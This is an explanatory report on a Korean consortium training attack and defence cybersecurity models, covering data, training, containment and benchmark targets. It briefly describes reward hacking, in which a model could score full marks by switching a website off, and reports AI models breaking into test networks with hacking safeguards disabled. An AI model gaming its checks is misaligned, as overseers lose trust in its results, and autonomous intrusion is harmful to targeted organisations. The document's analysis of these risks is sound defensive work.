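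Some critics think the project began too late to matter. Lee Yong-jun, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University, told 김 that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had started earlier and were widening their lead with each new version. Ten months is a long time at the pace AI is developing in 2026. Lee still saw an opening for a Korean model that focuses on the hacking groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia that target the country, and on protecting industries such as chips, energy and defence. That advantage is plausible, but it depends on data that foreign companies lack, much of which Korean security companies hold.

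### Data, revenue and competition

Those companies have good reasons to keep their best data to themselves. 박 reported in late November that the project still needed clear rules on who may use the results and how to divide the income. Without such rules, members might withhold data, and the model would learn too little about real attacks. Security companies also worry that a model trained on their data and expertise could compete with or replace their existing products.

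A company that sells threat intelligence subscriptions, for example, has spent years collecting the addresses attackers use, the malicious programs they spread and the habits of particular groups. If the model learns this, customers may be able to use it instead of subscribing. The consortium also plans to release the model openly for commercial use, so a rival that contributed nothing, such as a member of SK Telecom's losing team, could build a competing product on it.

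Naver Cloud's own plans give its partners more cause for concern. Sung told 장 that, besides a model, the company wants to make a security solution that combines a model with the tools needed for real security work. Several of its partners sell similar products. The consortium also intends to offer small and medium-sized companies free checks for vulnerabilities and attacks. Theori's product Xint uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, so a free alternative could take some of its smaller customers.

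So far the evidence of reluctance is weak. In September Naver Cloud said that 22 members were willing to provide data, and 박 described a concern without naming a company that had refused. S2W said it would mainly contribute threat intelligence it collects itself, the kind of data a company would be expected to guard. Jiran Security said it will supply data and, in exchange, use the trained model to add AI to its existing products and sell them.

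Jiran's bargain makes sense for a company that sells software, since a better model improves its products, but it is less attractive to a company whose main product is the data. Agreeing to provide data also doesn't guarantee its quality, because a company can hand over several terabytes of old logs and keep last month's findings for its paying customers. Naver Cloud is asking for records of how security experts worked through real attacks, including the attempts that failed. These are even more valuable, since they contain much of what a security company charges for.

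One remedy 박 proposes is to guarantee that companies which supply data can use the results in their own products. This is a weak incentive on its own, because an open release gives everyone else the same right. The consortium could offer a stronger incentive by giving contributors early versions of the model and helping them build it into their products before the public release. Naver Cloud's plan to share the government's GPUs for this work is a step towards this.

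Sharing revenue is harder because a model that anyone can download for free earns no licence fees, so the income has to come from services built around it. The consortium plans to help Korean security companies sell AI services through Naver Cloud Marketplace, Naver Cloud's online shop for business software. Contributors could receive a share of those sales, or of what Naver Cloud charges for running the model on its servers. Under the first arrangement, Naver Cloud would own the shop and might also sell a competing product in it.

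The members would then have to agree on what each contribution was worth. Payment by volume would favour companies with many firewall records over one with a small but unique file on a North Korean hacking group. A fairer method would measure how much each company's data improved the model, but that means training versions with and without it, which is expensive with more than twenty suppliers. Equal shares would be simple but would favour the companies that contributed least.

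The companies have little reason to hand over their most valuable data before they know the terms, because they cannot take it back once the model has been trained on it. At the February review, the ministry could ask to see a signed agreement on data and revenue before it releases the GPUs for the second five months.

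## How the attack and defence models are trained

Naver Cloud and LG AI Research are training two models on the same security data. Naver Cloud's model will concentrate on defence and LG's on attack. According to *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”* (박, 2026), the joint work was due to begin on 18 September 2026. The consortium first has to turn its members' records into training data. Each company then trains its own model and gives it security tasks to practise on. After that, the consortium will run the two models against each other and connect them to the tools that security staff use.

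### Why a defender wants an attack model

The attack model builds on LG's EXAONE, and the defence model belongs to HyperCLOVA X, Naver's family of language models. Naver began investing heavily in large models in the autumn of 2020 and showed the first HyperCLOVA in 2021, according to *HyperCLOVA X*, a company account on the European Commission website Futurium.

An attack model can help a public body decide which software flaws to repair first. A scan might list several hundred possible flaws when staff can repair only ten a week. Many may be harmless in practice, because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code or gains nothing by reaching it. The model can check by trying an attack on a sealed copy of the system. It also produces practice material for the defence model. Records of real intrusions are scarce and often incomplete, but an attack model can produce new, fully recorded cases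 every day.

Kim Jin-hwi of Naver Cloud gave a more practical reason, telling Han (2026) in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* that it would be difficult to reach the project's security goals in ten months with a single model.

The case for separate attack and defence models is open to doubt, because two models need more computing power than one and both jobs draw on much the same skills, such as reading code and reasoning through a long series of steps. Sung Nako of Naver Cloud told 장 that the companies will not fix the roles completely, and that after the project they want models that can do both jobs. The split also fits how the consortium formed. Two bids merged late, as 최 reported, which left one team with two base models. Assigning attack to one and defence to the other kept both companies in the work.

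There is still a technical case for a second model, because a model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes, and two models with different origins should miss different things. But both will learn about security from the same data, which won't include any type of attack that no member of the consortium has recorded.

### Turning 830 terabytes into training data

박 puts the raw material at 831.59 terabytes, in 126 items from 21 institutions. 장 counts 22 institutions willing to supply data, so one may have agreed but not yet delivered any. Naver Cloud had marked about 700 terabytes as candidates for high-quality data and in September was still checking whether it could train on them. This first selection kept about 84% of the material, and later steps will probably remove far more.

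The collection includes profiles of malicious programs, which record how each one entered a system, what it did there and what resulted. It also includes internet addresses and domains that attackers have used, servers that spread malicious programs, and server certificates. Wins Technet will add descriptions of attack behaviour that it extracts from raw network traffic, according to 김.

The size of the data in terabytes is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. Language models process text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word or part of a rare one, and a token of English takes up about four bytes. If all 830 terabytes were clean text, they would come to more than 200 trillion tokens, several times what a large model is usually trained on in all of pre-training. Much of the data is probably not clean text. A busy firewall can write thousands of log lines a second, nearly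 all of them records of ordinary connections it allowed, and the millionth such line adds almost nothing to the first thousand. Captured network traffic is often encrypted, which makes it noise to a model.

The consortium will have about 1.8 trillion tokens if 1% of the 700 terabytes survives, and about 175 billion if 0.1% does. Both percentages are guesses. In a pre-training run of 15 trillion tokens, security data would make up about an eighth of the total in the first case and about 1% in the second, and general text and code would have to supply the rest.

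Naver Cloud plans to clean and filter, label, structure, tokenise and sample the material. In the earlier example of the district office's permit website, the server might write two million log lines in a day. Cleaning removes damaged and duplicate records. An analyst then labels the rest, marking the request with the four-hundred-character permit number as an attack and the night-time login as the work of the same intruder. Labelling is slow because it requires someone who can establish what happened. Structuring combines those two lines and the firewall's record of the same visit into a single account, in the right order.

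Tokenising converts the training text into numbers. A common word usually becomes one token, but the long strings of digits and letters in a log break up into many, so a page of logs takes more computation to train on than a page of prose. Sampling determines how often each type of material appears in training. If attacks were as rare in the training data as they are in real logs, a model could be right more than 99% of the time by labelling every line harmless, so developers usually include attacks much more often than they occur.

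Jeon Eun-suk, who heads the security business at LG CNS, expects the data cleaning to fit into the project's ten months. Jeon told 남 (2026), in *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*, that the data fall into recognisable types and that a separate cleaning routine for each type would be enough. That is plausible for firewall logs, which machines write in a fixed format. Incident reports are harder to clean because people write them differently, and they probably contain more worth learning.

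Some of the collection will go out of date because attackers change addresses often. A model that had memorised last year's list would raise alarms about machines that now belong to someone else. Such lists are more useful in a database that the model can search, while training is better suited to attackers' habits, such as how a particular group prepares a new server. Jeon also counts on Korean data about North Korean attacks, and says demand for this data is one reason foreign customers subscribe to Korean threat intelligence.

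The most valuable records may be those of experts at work. An incident report might record that the intruder came in through the permit page. A record of the investigation would show that the analyst first suspected a stolen password, spent two hours on the logins, found nothing, noticed a gap in the web log and only then looked at the permit page. Sung told 장 that a model needs examples of how people solve complex problems before it can practise on such problems, and that these examples are hard to find on the internet. They may be hard to find inside companies too, since many keep only the final report, and those that keep both may not want to share them.

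### Customer and personal data

LG CNS has run a security monitoring centre since 2005, so it has two decades of data, some of it from customers. Jeon told 서 (2026), in *LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표"*, that the company would rely mainly on its own data, use customer data only where the customer had agreed, and de-identify personal details separately. According to 남, LG CNS will also filter out business secrets. 한 (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드-LG CNS 컨소, 사이버보안 특화 AI 모델 개발 출사표* that Naver Cloud points to its experience with encrypting and isolating data under the government's security certification for public cloud services.

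If LG CNS de-identified a log by deleting every user name and internet address, nobody could tell that a night-time login and a strange permit request came from the same intruder, and the log would lose most of its value for training. The usual solution is to give each user one invented name and use it throughout. This keeps each user's actions linked, but it also preserves their pattern of behaviour, so someone who knows when a certain official logs in might recognise them. A customer's consent is also separate from the consent of the people whose logins are in its records.

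The consortium plans to publish the models, so mistakes in filtering the training data would be hard to undo. Language models sometimes memorise unusual strings from their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. A filter that looks for names and resident registration numbers would miss a description of a power company's internal network, which identifies no one but would be useful to an attacker. LG CNS has promised to remove business secrets, which in principle covers such descriptions, but software can find registration numbers much more easily than secrets. The consortium could test for leaks by planting invented secrets in the training data and then trying to extract them from the finished model.

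### From scratch or from an existing model

Bae's July plan was to train models that Korea already had, and LG's part of the project is close to that. 최 called LG's method fine-tuning in August, and 박 called it continued pre-training in September. These descriptions are compatible, and Han reports both additional training and fine-tuning. LG continues pre-training a finished EXAONE model on a large amount of security material, then fine-tunes it.

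Naver Cloud is training its model from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of those of a previously trained model. This seems to contradict the consortium's statement that the defence model is based on HyperCLOVA X. Both can be true if "HyperCLOVA X" refers to the design, software and general training data that Naver has built up over the years, and not to the old parameters.

Training a new model from scratch lets Naver Cloud include security material throughout pre-training, choose a tokeniser that handles logs and code well, and keep a record of everything that went into the model. That record would help if anyone again questioned how Korean its model is.

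The disadvantage of this training is its cost. Naver Cloud has committed 4,000 B200 GPUs, which 장 values at about 200 billion won. The training itself costs less than that, because Naver installed the hardware in January and will still own it when the project ends. A rental price is a better estimate of the training cost. At the rate implied by 방's valuation of the ministry's GPU time, using Naver's 4,000 GPUs for a month and a half would cost roughly 47 to 70 billion won.

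The security work alone probably doesn't justify the expense of training a new model. Even if security data made up an eighth of the training, Naver Cloud would spend most of the money on teaching the model general language and programming, which its existing models already have to some degree. LG can train EXAONE on the same security data in a much shorter run. But Naver Cloud also gets a new base model, which it could use for other products. Sung told Han that a good security model would trigger demand for GPUs and for cloud services, which Naver Cloud sells.

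One problem with LG's method is that a model trained only on security material can lose some of its earlier abilities, so developers usually keep general text and code in the mix. Some loss may be acceptable. Sung said Naver Cloud's own model could give up part of its ability in science and mathematics if it became strong in security, though developers would need to test whether specialising brings that gain.

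LG is also still developing EXAONE. Han says the starting point is LG's "third-generation" foundation model, which may mean the model for the third round of the independent programme. The security team has to choose a version to start from, so if LG AI Research releases a better EXAONE in the spring, the team can either stay with the older one or repeat its security training on the new one. The two projects also compete for people. Jeon said LG CNS would keep dedicated staff on the essential security tasks and move some specialists around as the schedules required.

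The project will be a weak test of whether training from scratch is worth the money. Both companies use the same security data, but their models have different base designs, amounts of computing power and jobs, so if one does better, nobody will be able to say which of these differences was the cause.

LG can more easily produce a usable model in 2026 because it is starting from one that already works, whereas Naver Cloud's will be of little use until much of its pre-training is done. If LG CNS gives its planned demonstration in December, it is more likely to use EXAONE than Naver Cloud's model.

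### Two sizes for one model

Naver Cloud expects to have a model with about 300 billion parameters for the February review. Most reports of the project give about 700 billion, which according to Park is the size both companies eventually aim to reach.

Naver Cloud could use the smaller model to find the best mixture of data and then train the larger one from scratch, or it could enlarge the smaller model and continue training it. LG has a similar choice, because continued pre-training does not normally change the number of parameters. Unless LG starts with an EXAONE model of about 700 billion parameters, it has to enlarge the model at some point.

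Both final models will use a mixture of experts. In this design, the model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to process each token, or piece of text. A 700-billion-parameter model that uses one parameter in twenty for each token needs about as much computation per token as a 35-billion-parameter model without experts.

The mixture-of-experts design saves little memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs them. At one byte per parameter, 700 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes. But the design greatly reduces the computation needed for training, and a ten-month project would be very hard to complete without that saving.

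### Who supplies the computing power

The amount of computing in a training run can be estimated by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. The estimate below assumes that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed and that Naver Cloud's run lasts 45 days. The 45-day figure is based on Naver's statement in January, reported by 김, that its new cluster would shorten a large training job from about 18 months to a month and a half. The actual run may be longer or shorter.

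4,000 GPUs × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.9 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

For the other two suppliers, the same calculation uses the full ten months and, for LG's older H200s, a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Supplier | GPUs | Time | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 4,000 B200 | 45 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ministry | 256 B200 | 10 months | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| LG | 256 H200 | 10 months | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

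The ministry's GPUs would need ten months to do what Naver Cloud's can do in about 20 days. The utilisation figure is a guess, but it applies equally to both sets of GPUs, so it doesn't change the ratio. If Naver Cloud kept all 4,000 GPUs on the project for the full ten months, it would supply more than 90% of the total compute.

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. With 35 billion parameters in use and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Naver Cloud's cluster could do this in about ten days, and the ministry's GPUs in a little over five months. Real runs take longer because hardware fails and engineers have to stop and restart. Without the mixture of experts, all 700 billion parameters would be in use and pre-training would take twenty times as long, about 200 days even on Naver Cloud's cluster.

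The ministry's GPUs have just enough capacity to pre-train a model of the final size, but doing so would take all the time before the February review and leave the other five months for everything else. They suit Bae's July plan much better. Korea is getting a security model trained from scratch because Naver already owned the GPUs and chose to use them for it.

LG has 256 GPUs, far fewer than Naver Cloud, but continued pre-training takes much less compute than training from scratch. By the same rule, LG's GPUs would need about 24 days to train a model on one trillion tokens of security and general text.

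### Practising on tasks with a checkable result

After pre-training, a model may be able to explain how to investigate an intrusion but fail when it has to do so. Post-training, the main planned use of the ministry's GPUs, is meant to correct this. The model first learns by imitation from the experts' records, then practises through reinforcement learning.

Suppose the task is to repair the permit website. The developers put a copy of the faulty program in a sealed test environment and ask the model for a corrected version. Software then checks whether the known attack still works and whether residents can still look up their permits. The attempt scores 1 if the attack fails and the website works, and 0 otherwise.

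One common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Nobody has to label the good steps, because over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear in successes more often than useless ones.

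If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Sung wants demonstrations first. A model that solves a hard task once in 10,000 tries has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If expert records raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about 96%. A modest number of good records can therefore determine whether the more expensive practice works at all.

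Security suits this type of training better than many fields because software can often check the result. But some tasks, such as assessing whether an investigator's account of a break-in is correct and complete, depend partly on judgement, and for these the developers need experts to write down the right answer in advance. Sung told Han that the consortium's strength was having specialists with hacking skills who create the test data and define the environments themselves. They also have to anticipate shortcuts. For example, if the check for the permit website tested only whether the attack failed, a model could get full marks by switching the website off.

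The table's figure for the ministry's GPUs is probably too high for this work. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing out attempts and waiting for tools to finish, and GPU utilisation during those steps is well below 40%. Even so, 256 GPUs for ten months is a useful amount, and much more useful for this work than for pre-training.

### Setting the two models against each other

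LG CNS told 서 that the companies would first improve each model separately and then have the two test each other. When one model fails to detect an attack, the other finds it, and the missed attack becomes new training material. In 장's description of the same cycle, the attack model looks for a vulnerability and works out a route into the system, the defence model tries to detect and block the attack, and then they start again.

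In the permit example, each round would begin with a fresh copy of the district office's system in a closed environment. The attack model tries to reach a target file the developers have placed there, and software records whether it succeeds. The defence model gets only what a real defender would have, such as logs and source code, and must identify and stop the intrusion. If it misses the intrusion, the developers add the complete record of the attack, along with the correct answer, to its training data. If it stops the intrusion, the failed attempt goes back to the attack model.

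Training the attack and defence models against each other deals with a weakness of historical data, which contain only attacks that someone noticed. It also keeps the tasks at a useful level of difficulty, provided the two models are about equally good. If the attack model wins every time, the defence model's attempts all score 0 and it has no successes to learn from. If the attack model never wins, it has the same problem. In either case, the developers may have to hold back the stronger model or train the weaker one against earlier versions of it.

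A bigger risk is that each model learns to beat only the other. The attack model might find that an odd type of request always confuses the defence model and keep using it, while the defence model learns to catch that request and little else. Both would improve by the project's own measures without getting any better against a North Korean hacking group. The developers can limit this by keeping real incidents in the training data and by having human specialists, such as LG CNS's red team, regularly attack the defence model.

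The training cycle also has to include long periods without attacks. A defence model trained only on systems under attack will learn to predict an attack every time. In a district office, where nearly every log line is harmless, it would raise false alarms all day.

The schedule for this training is tight. Each model has to be reasonably competent on its own before it can learn much from the other, and Naver Cloud won't have its 300-billion-parameter version until February. The models will probably learn the most from each other between then and the field trials in June, the same months in which the companies have to produce the 700-billion-parameter models.

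The attack model must be contained during training as well as afterwards. 남 reports that LG CNS will run attack simulations in an environment cut off from outside networks, give the models as few access rights as possible, monitor what the agents do and require human approval for risky actions.

### The harness

A model on its own can only take in and produce text. The harness gives it access to tools. At the district office, the harness would let the model search the logs, read the website's source code and run a test on a copy of the site. The model replies with a request, such as a search for unusually long permit numbers. The harness runs the search and returns the twelve matching lines, which the model uses to produce its next request. This continues until the model reports a result or reaches a limit that the staff have set. Because the harness returns only the matching lines, the model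 doesn't have to process several million log lines at once, which would be too much for it.

Han reports that the consortium wants the model to set its own intermediate goals, choose and run the right security tools, and check the results. The harness will also connect the two models in one workflow. The attack model could test whether a suspected flaw is real, the defence model could write the repair, and the attack model could then try to exploit the flaw again. An office would get fewer false reports this way, but it would have to run two very large models.

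Sung said the model also needs an environment to practise in while it trains. The closer that environment is to the real system, the more of the training carries over. Building a realistic one is difficult because the consortium has 14 security companies and institutions, whose products use different commands and report the same event in different ways. A model that has practised with one company's log search may do worse with another's until it has trained on that one too.

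Developers can improve a harness in days without changing the model's parameters, and can switch it to a better model later. LG CNS was working on security agents and its own harness before the project started, according to 남. An existing EXAONE with some security training and a good harness could therefore be useful long before either 700-billion-parameter model is ready.

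## How good the models must be, and how that is tested

Both companies have set targets for their models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. LG wants its attack model to reach at least 80% of GLM-5.3's score on the CyberGym benchmark. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Naver Cloud wants its defence model to enter "group 4" on Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench. 장 reported both targets in September. LG's target works out at about 68% of CyberGym's tasks, a level that an older Chinese model had passed before the ministry chose a winner. Outsiders cannot check Naver Cloud's target until the company explains what group 4 is.

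### Targets that do not match

LG CNS has a higher goal, which Jeon Eun-suk told 서 was 100% of global models' performance in security. 박 gives that as the goal of the whole consortium and reports that Jeon also wants to try for first place in the world on the benchmarks. Jeon reasons that the companies can hardly raise every general ability at once but could reach the global level by concentrating on security.

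The 80% and 100% targets are compatible if they have different dates. 장 gives the two benchmark targets alongside the 300-billion-parameter model due for the February review, so they may be interim goals, with parity to follow in July. The team sets its own goals and could lose its government GPUs if it misses them, so it has a reason to choose a February target it is sure to reach.

"Group 4" is harder to interpret. The ExCyTIn-Bench paper gives each model an average score between 0 and 1 and does not sort models into groups. Naver Cloud called the test "msf-excytin-bench", so it may have meant a separate ranking, perhaps one on Microsoft's own platform. Some rankings put similar scores together in bands. Group 4 could be in the middle of the table if group 1 is the best band, or near the top if the numbers run the other way. Naver Cloud could clear this up by publishing the underlying score.

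### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. For each flaw, the UC Berkeley team recovered the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair. They dropped near-duplicates and flaws with vague descriptions, which left 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects.

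In the main task, the model gets the unrepaired source code and a short description of the flaw, including its rough location and cause. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program, see what happens and try again. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one, which shows that the model has triggered the described flaw and not a different one. The score is the share of tasks solved.

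Suppose the program reads image files, and the flaw is that it uses the width stated in the file without checking it and so writes past the end of its memory. The model has to build a file with a false width that is otherwise valid enough to reach the faulty line. Much of the difficulty is in getting the file through every earlier check. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite.

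The description helps a great deal. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's model, repeats the paper's figures for GPT-4.1 at four levels of help. GPT-4.1 solved 3.45% of the tasks from the code alone, 9.36% with the description, and 17.12% when it also had the repair and the location of the crash. LG's target therefore mostly concerns confirming a flaw that someone has already reported. That is useful to an office with several hundred possible flaws in its repair queue, but it differs from finding unknown ones.

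Scores on CyberGym have risen fast. In the original tests, the best model without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 with reasoning solved 22.0%. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, according to *숭실대 AI안전성연구센터 "MS와 버금 세계적 보안AI 개발* (방, 2026). At the end of August, the best models in CyberGym's common test set-up scored about 85%.

### What the 80% target comes to

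GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on the day Z.ai announced it in August. The target follows directly:

0.80 × 84.5% = 67.6%, or about 1,019 of the 1,507 tasks

On 18 August, eight days before bidding for the Korean project closed, CyberGym's public leaderboard listed GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same series, at 68.7%. An attack model that only just met LG's target would score slightly lower.

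The highest scores come from systems that combine one or more models with a specialised harness. TrendAI, a security company, reported that its system solved 97% of the tasks. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reached 93.63% with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and later reached 95.02%.

| Model or system | CyberGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning, 2025 | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues |
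| GLM-5 | 43.2% | noze |
| LG's target for its attack model | 67.6% | 80% of GLM-5.3's score |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | noze |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 방 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | Axios |
| NSFOCUS's system with GLM-5.2 | 93.6% | NSFOCUS |
| TrendAI's system | 97% | TrendAI |

If LG's model met its target of 67.6%, it would still fail about 490 tasks, while TrendAI's system failed about 45. The comparison is a little unfair to LG, because its target is meant for comparing one model with another, not with a whole system. But a public body will use a whole system, and the target is low by that standard.

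LG's target means little until LG names the harness it will use, because the harness has a large effect on the score. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in Claude Code. Tencent (2026) put the same model into its own harness, in which one agent directs several others, and reached 84.0%. Researchers at Soongsil University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 66.6% to 91.0% in a similar way. Tencent's gain of about 15 points is almost as large as the gap between LG's target and GLM-5.3's score. LG could therefore reach 67.6% with a mediocre model and a very good harness. That combination would still be useful, but it would not show that months of security training had improved EXAONE.

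Some of the success may not be due to AI. TrendAI found that its system used no AI in nearly a third of the tasks it solved, and that ordinary fuzzing did better than hours of AI reasoning on roughly a quarter of the tasks. This is less surprising given that Google originally found these flaws by fuzzing.

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives three scores for Microsoft's multi-model system. It got 96% when any crash counted, 90.4% when at least one of its attempts had to match the flaw in the description, and 86.3% under a rule introduced in July that requires the system to choose a single attempt as its answer. If LG used the most generous rule and compared the result with a GLM-5.3 score under the strictest, its model would gain several points from the difference in rules alone.

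Test set-ups can also leak the answer. Tencent's first procedure gave its agents feedback from the repaired version of the program, which a real investigator would not have. The company replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer before it got its 84.0% result.

Jeon hopes for first place on CyberGym, but there is hardly a first place left to win. According to 방, the leaderboard now labels every system above 90% a "leading system" and lists these systems in random order.

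### ExCyTIn-Bench

The defence benchmark, *ExCyTIn-Bench*, tests whether a model can work out what an intruder did. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built it by acting out eight attacks on a Microsoft cloud account set up for a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. Each copied a real attack, such as a ransomware campaign or an email fraud. The logs fill 57 database tables, which mix traces of the attacks with records of ordinary activity.

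The questions come from a map of each attack. Every alert from the security software mentions accounts, addresses or files, and the map links alerts that mention the same account. The researchers picked pairs of alerts, used one as the starting point and had a language model write a question whose answer was in the other. Microsoft (2025) presents this as an improvement on multiple-choice tests, which a model can often pass by guessing. The method produced 7,542 questions, and the test uses 589 of them.

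A question of this kind about the district office might mention an alert for a night-time login and ask which internet address the intruder first used against the permit page. The model gets no description of the tables, so it has to explore them, write database queries, and trace the account to a machine and the machine to the web log. In the main experiment, it had 25 steps to do this.

A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn part of a point for correct intermediate findings. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the step after it. A model that identified the right account and machine but gave the wrong address could score 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. A model can therefore average 0.6 while solving fewer than 60% of the questions.

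GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the comparison, averaged 0.293. SC Media reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 led with 56.2%. In a later version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025, leads with 0.606. The best models of December 2026 are several generations newer and probably score well above that, so Naver Cloud should not treat 0.606 as the world's best score.

Scores on this test, too, depend partly on how the model is used. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.39 on a shorter version of the test when the researchers gave it rules and worked examples drawn from the training questions.

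A more important finding for public bodies is that GPT-4o did best when other software had already picked out the suspicious events. It scored 0.459 when the researchers gave it a database of only alerts, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with only raw logs. This is partly because the questions come from alerts. But a new kind of attack may trigger no alerts, and the defence model would then have to start from the raw logs, where GPT-4o was weakest. Microsoft has since published another benchmark, CTI-REALM, which tests how well models write the rules that raise alerts. The consortium has not named it as a target.

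### How far the frontier has moved

Matching "global models" becomes harder every few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

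The newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version against a company with an alert security team would find this harder. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

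Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, found clearer limits. It reports that the model succeeded every time on individual tasks in attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On tasks in avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Open-weight models are behind the best private models, whose developers don't release the parameters. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, performed at the level the best private models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, which puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best private models in March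 or April 2026.

Barry's result also suggests that CyberGym no longer separates the strongest models well. In Z.ai's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although a broader index puts it half a year behind. It scored below both models on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn real flaws into working attacks.

If LG's model equalled GLM-5.3 when the project ends in July 2027, it would match the best private models of some 15 months earlier. The 80% target is lower than that. A model at that level could still be valuable to a public body with no AI tools, because GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.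 But the project's supporters justify it by pointing to Mythos, and meeting the 80% target would not bring Korea level with the current version of Mythos.

### Can a smaller, specialised model keep up?

Sung Nako of Naver Cloud concedes that the consortium cannot match the resources behind the largest general models. He told 장 that some developers had already got similar performance from a much smaller model by concentrating on one field. The evidence from security gives his argument some support, but not enough.

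GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for specialised training. Z.ai kept the design of GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the improvement entirely to fine-tuning. Axios reports that Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. This is close to LG's plan, and the resulting model beat leading American ones on CyberGym. But GLM-5.3 is large, with 753 billion parameters, about as many as are planned for the final Korean models and two and a half times as many as Naver Cloud's February version. Z.ai also started from a model that was already strong at programming. GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence that security practice improves a good large model, but it provides little evidence on whether such practice can make up for a weaker or smaller one.

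In the CyberGym paper, Wang and colleagues also evaluated models fine-tuned to repair ordinary software bugs, a skill close to the one CyberGym tests. These models solved at most 2.0% of the tasks, while the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. The specialised models were also small, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their size from that of their narrow training. It still suggests that a model trained on one set of security tasks may perform poorly on another.

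Microsoft pairs a compact security model, designed to handle up to 90% of the work in its multi-model system, with GPT-5.4, which takes the hardest tasks. Suleyman and Gallot say this costs half as much as the company's previous best combination. Their published scores are for the two models together, so they are better evidence that specialising saves money than that a specialised model can replace a large one.

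These cases suggest that security training will probably improve EXAONE, but probably won't make a 300-billion-parameter model match the systems at the top of the table. AISI's results also suggest this, because the models that broke into Zero Energy are general-purpose. A long intrusion requires planning, programming and recovering from mistakes, which are general abilities. Sung's offer to give up some performance in science and mathematics is safe only if the model keeps those abilities.

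LG could easily test its own part of the claim. It has the EXAONE model from before the security training, so it can run both versions on the same tasks in the same harness, and the difference will be what the training added. Naver Cloud cannot make as direct a comparison because it is training from scratch. It could compare its new model with an older HyperCLOVA X, but the two would differ in much more than their security data.

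### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither target covers false alarms, which may decide whether anyone keeps using the defence model. In every ExCyTIn-Bench question, an attack has already taken place, but staff in a real office have to find out whether there was one. Suppose the office's servers write two million log lines a day, 20 of them from an intruder. If the model catches all 20 but also flags one in every thousand harmless lines, staff get about 2,020 alarms, of which only 1% are real. For half the alarms to be real, the model could flag no more than one harmless line in 100,000. Two models with the same ExCyTIn-Bench score could have very different false alarm rates.

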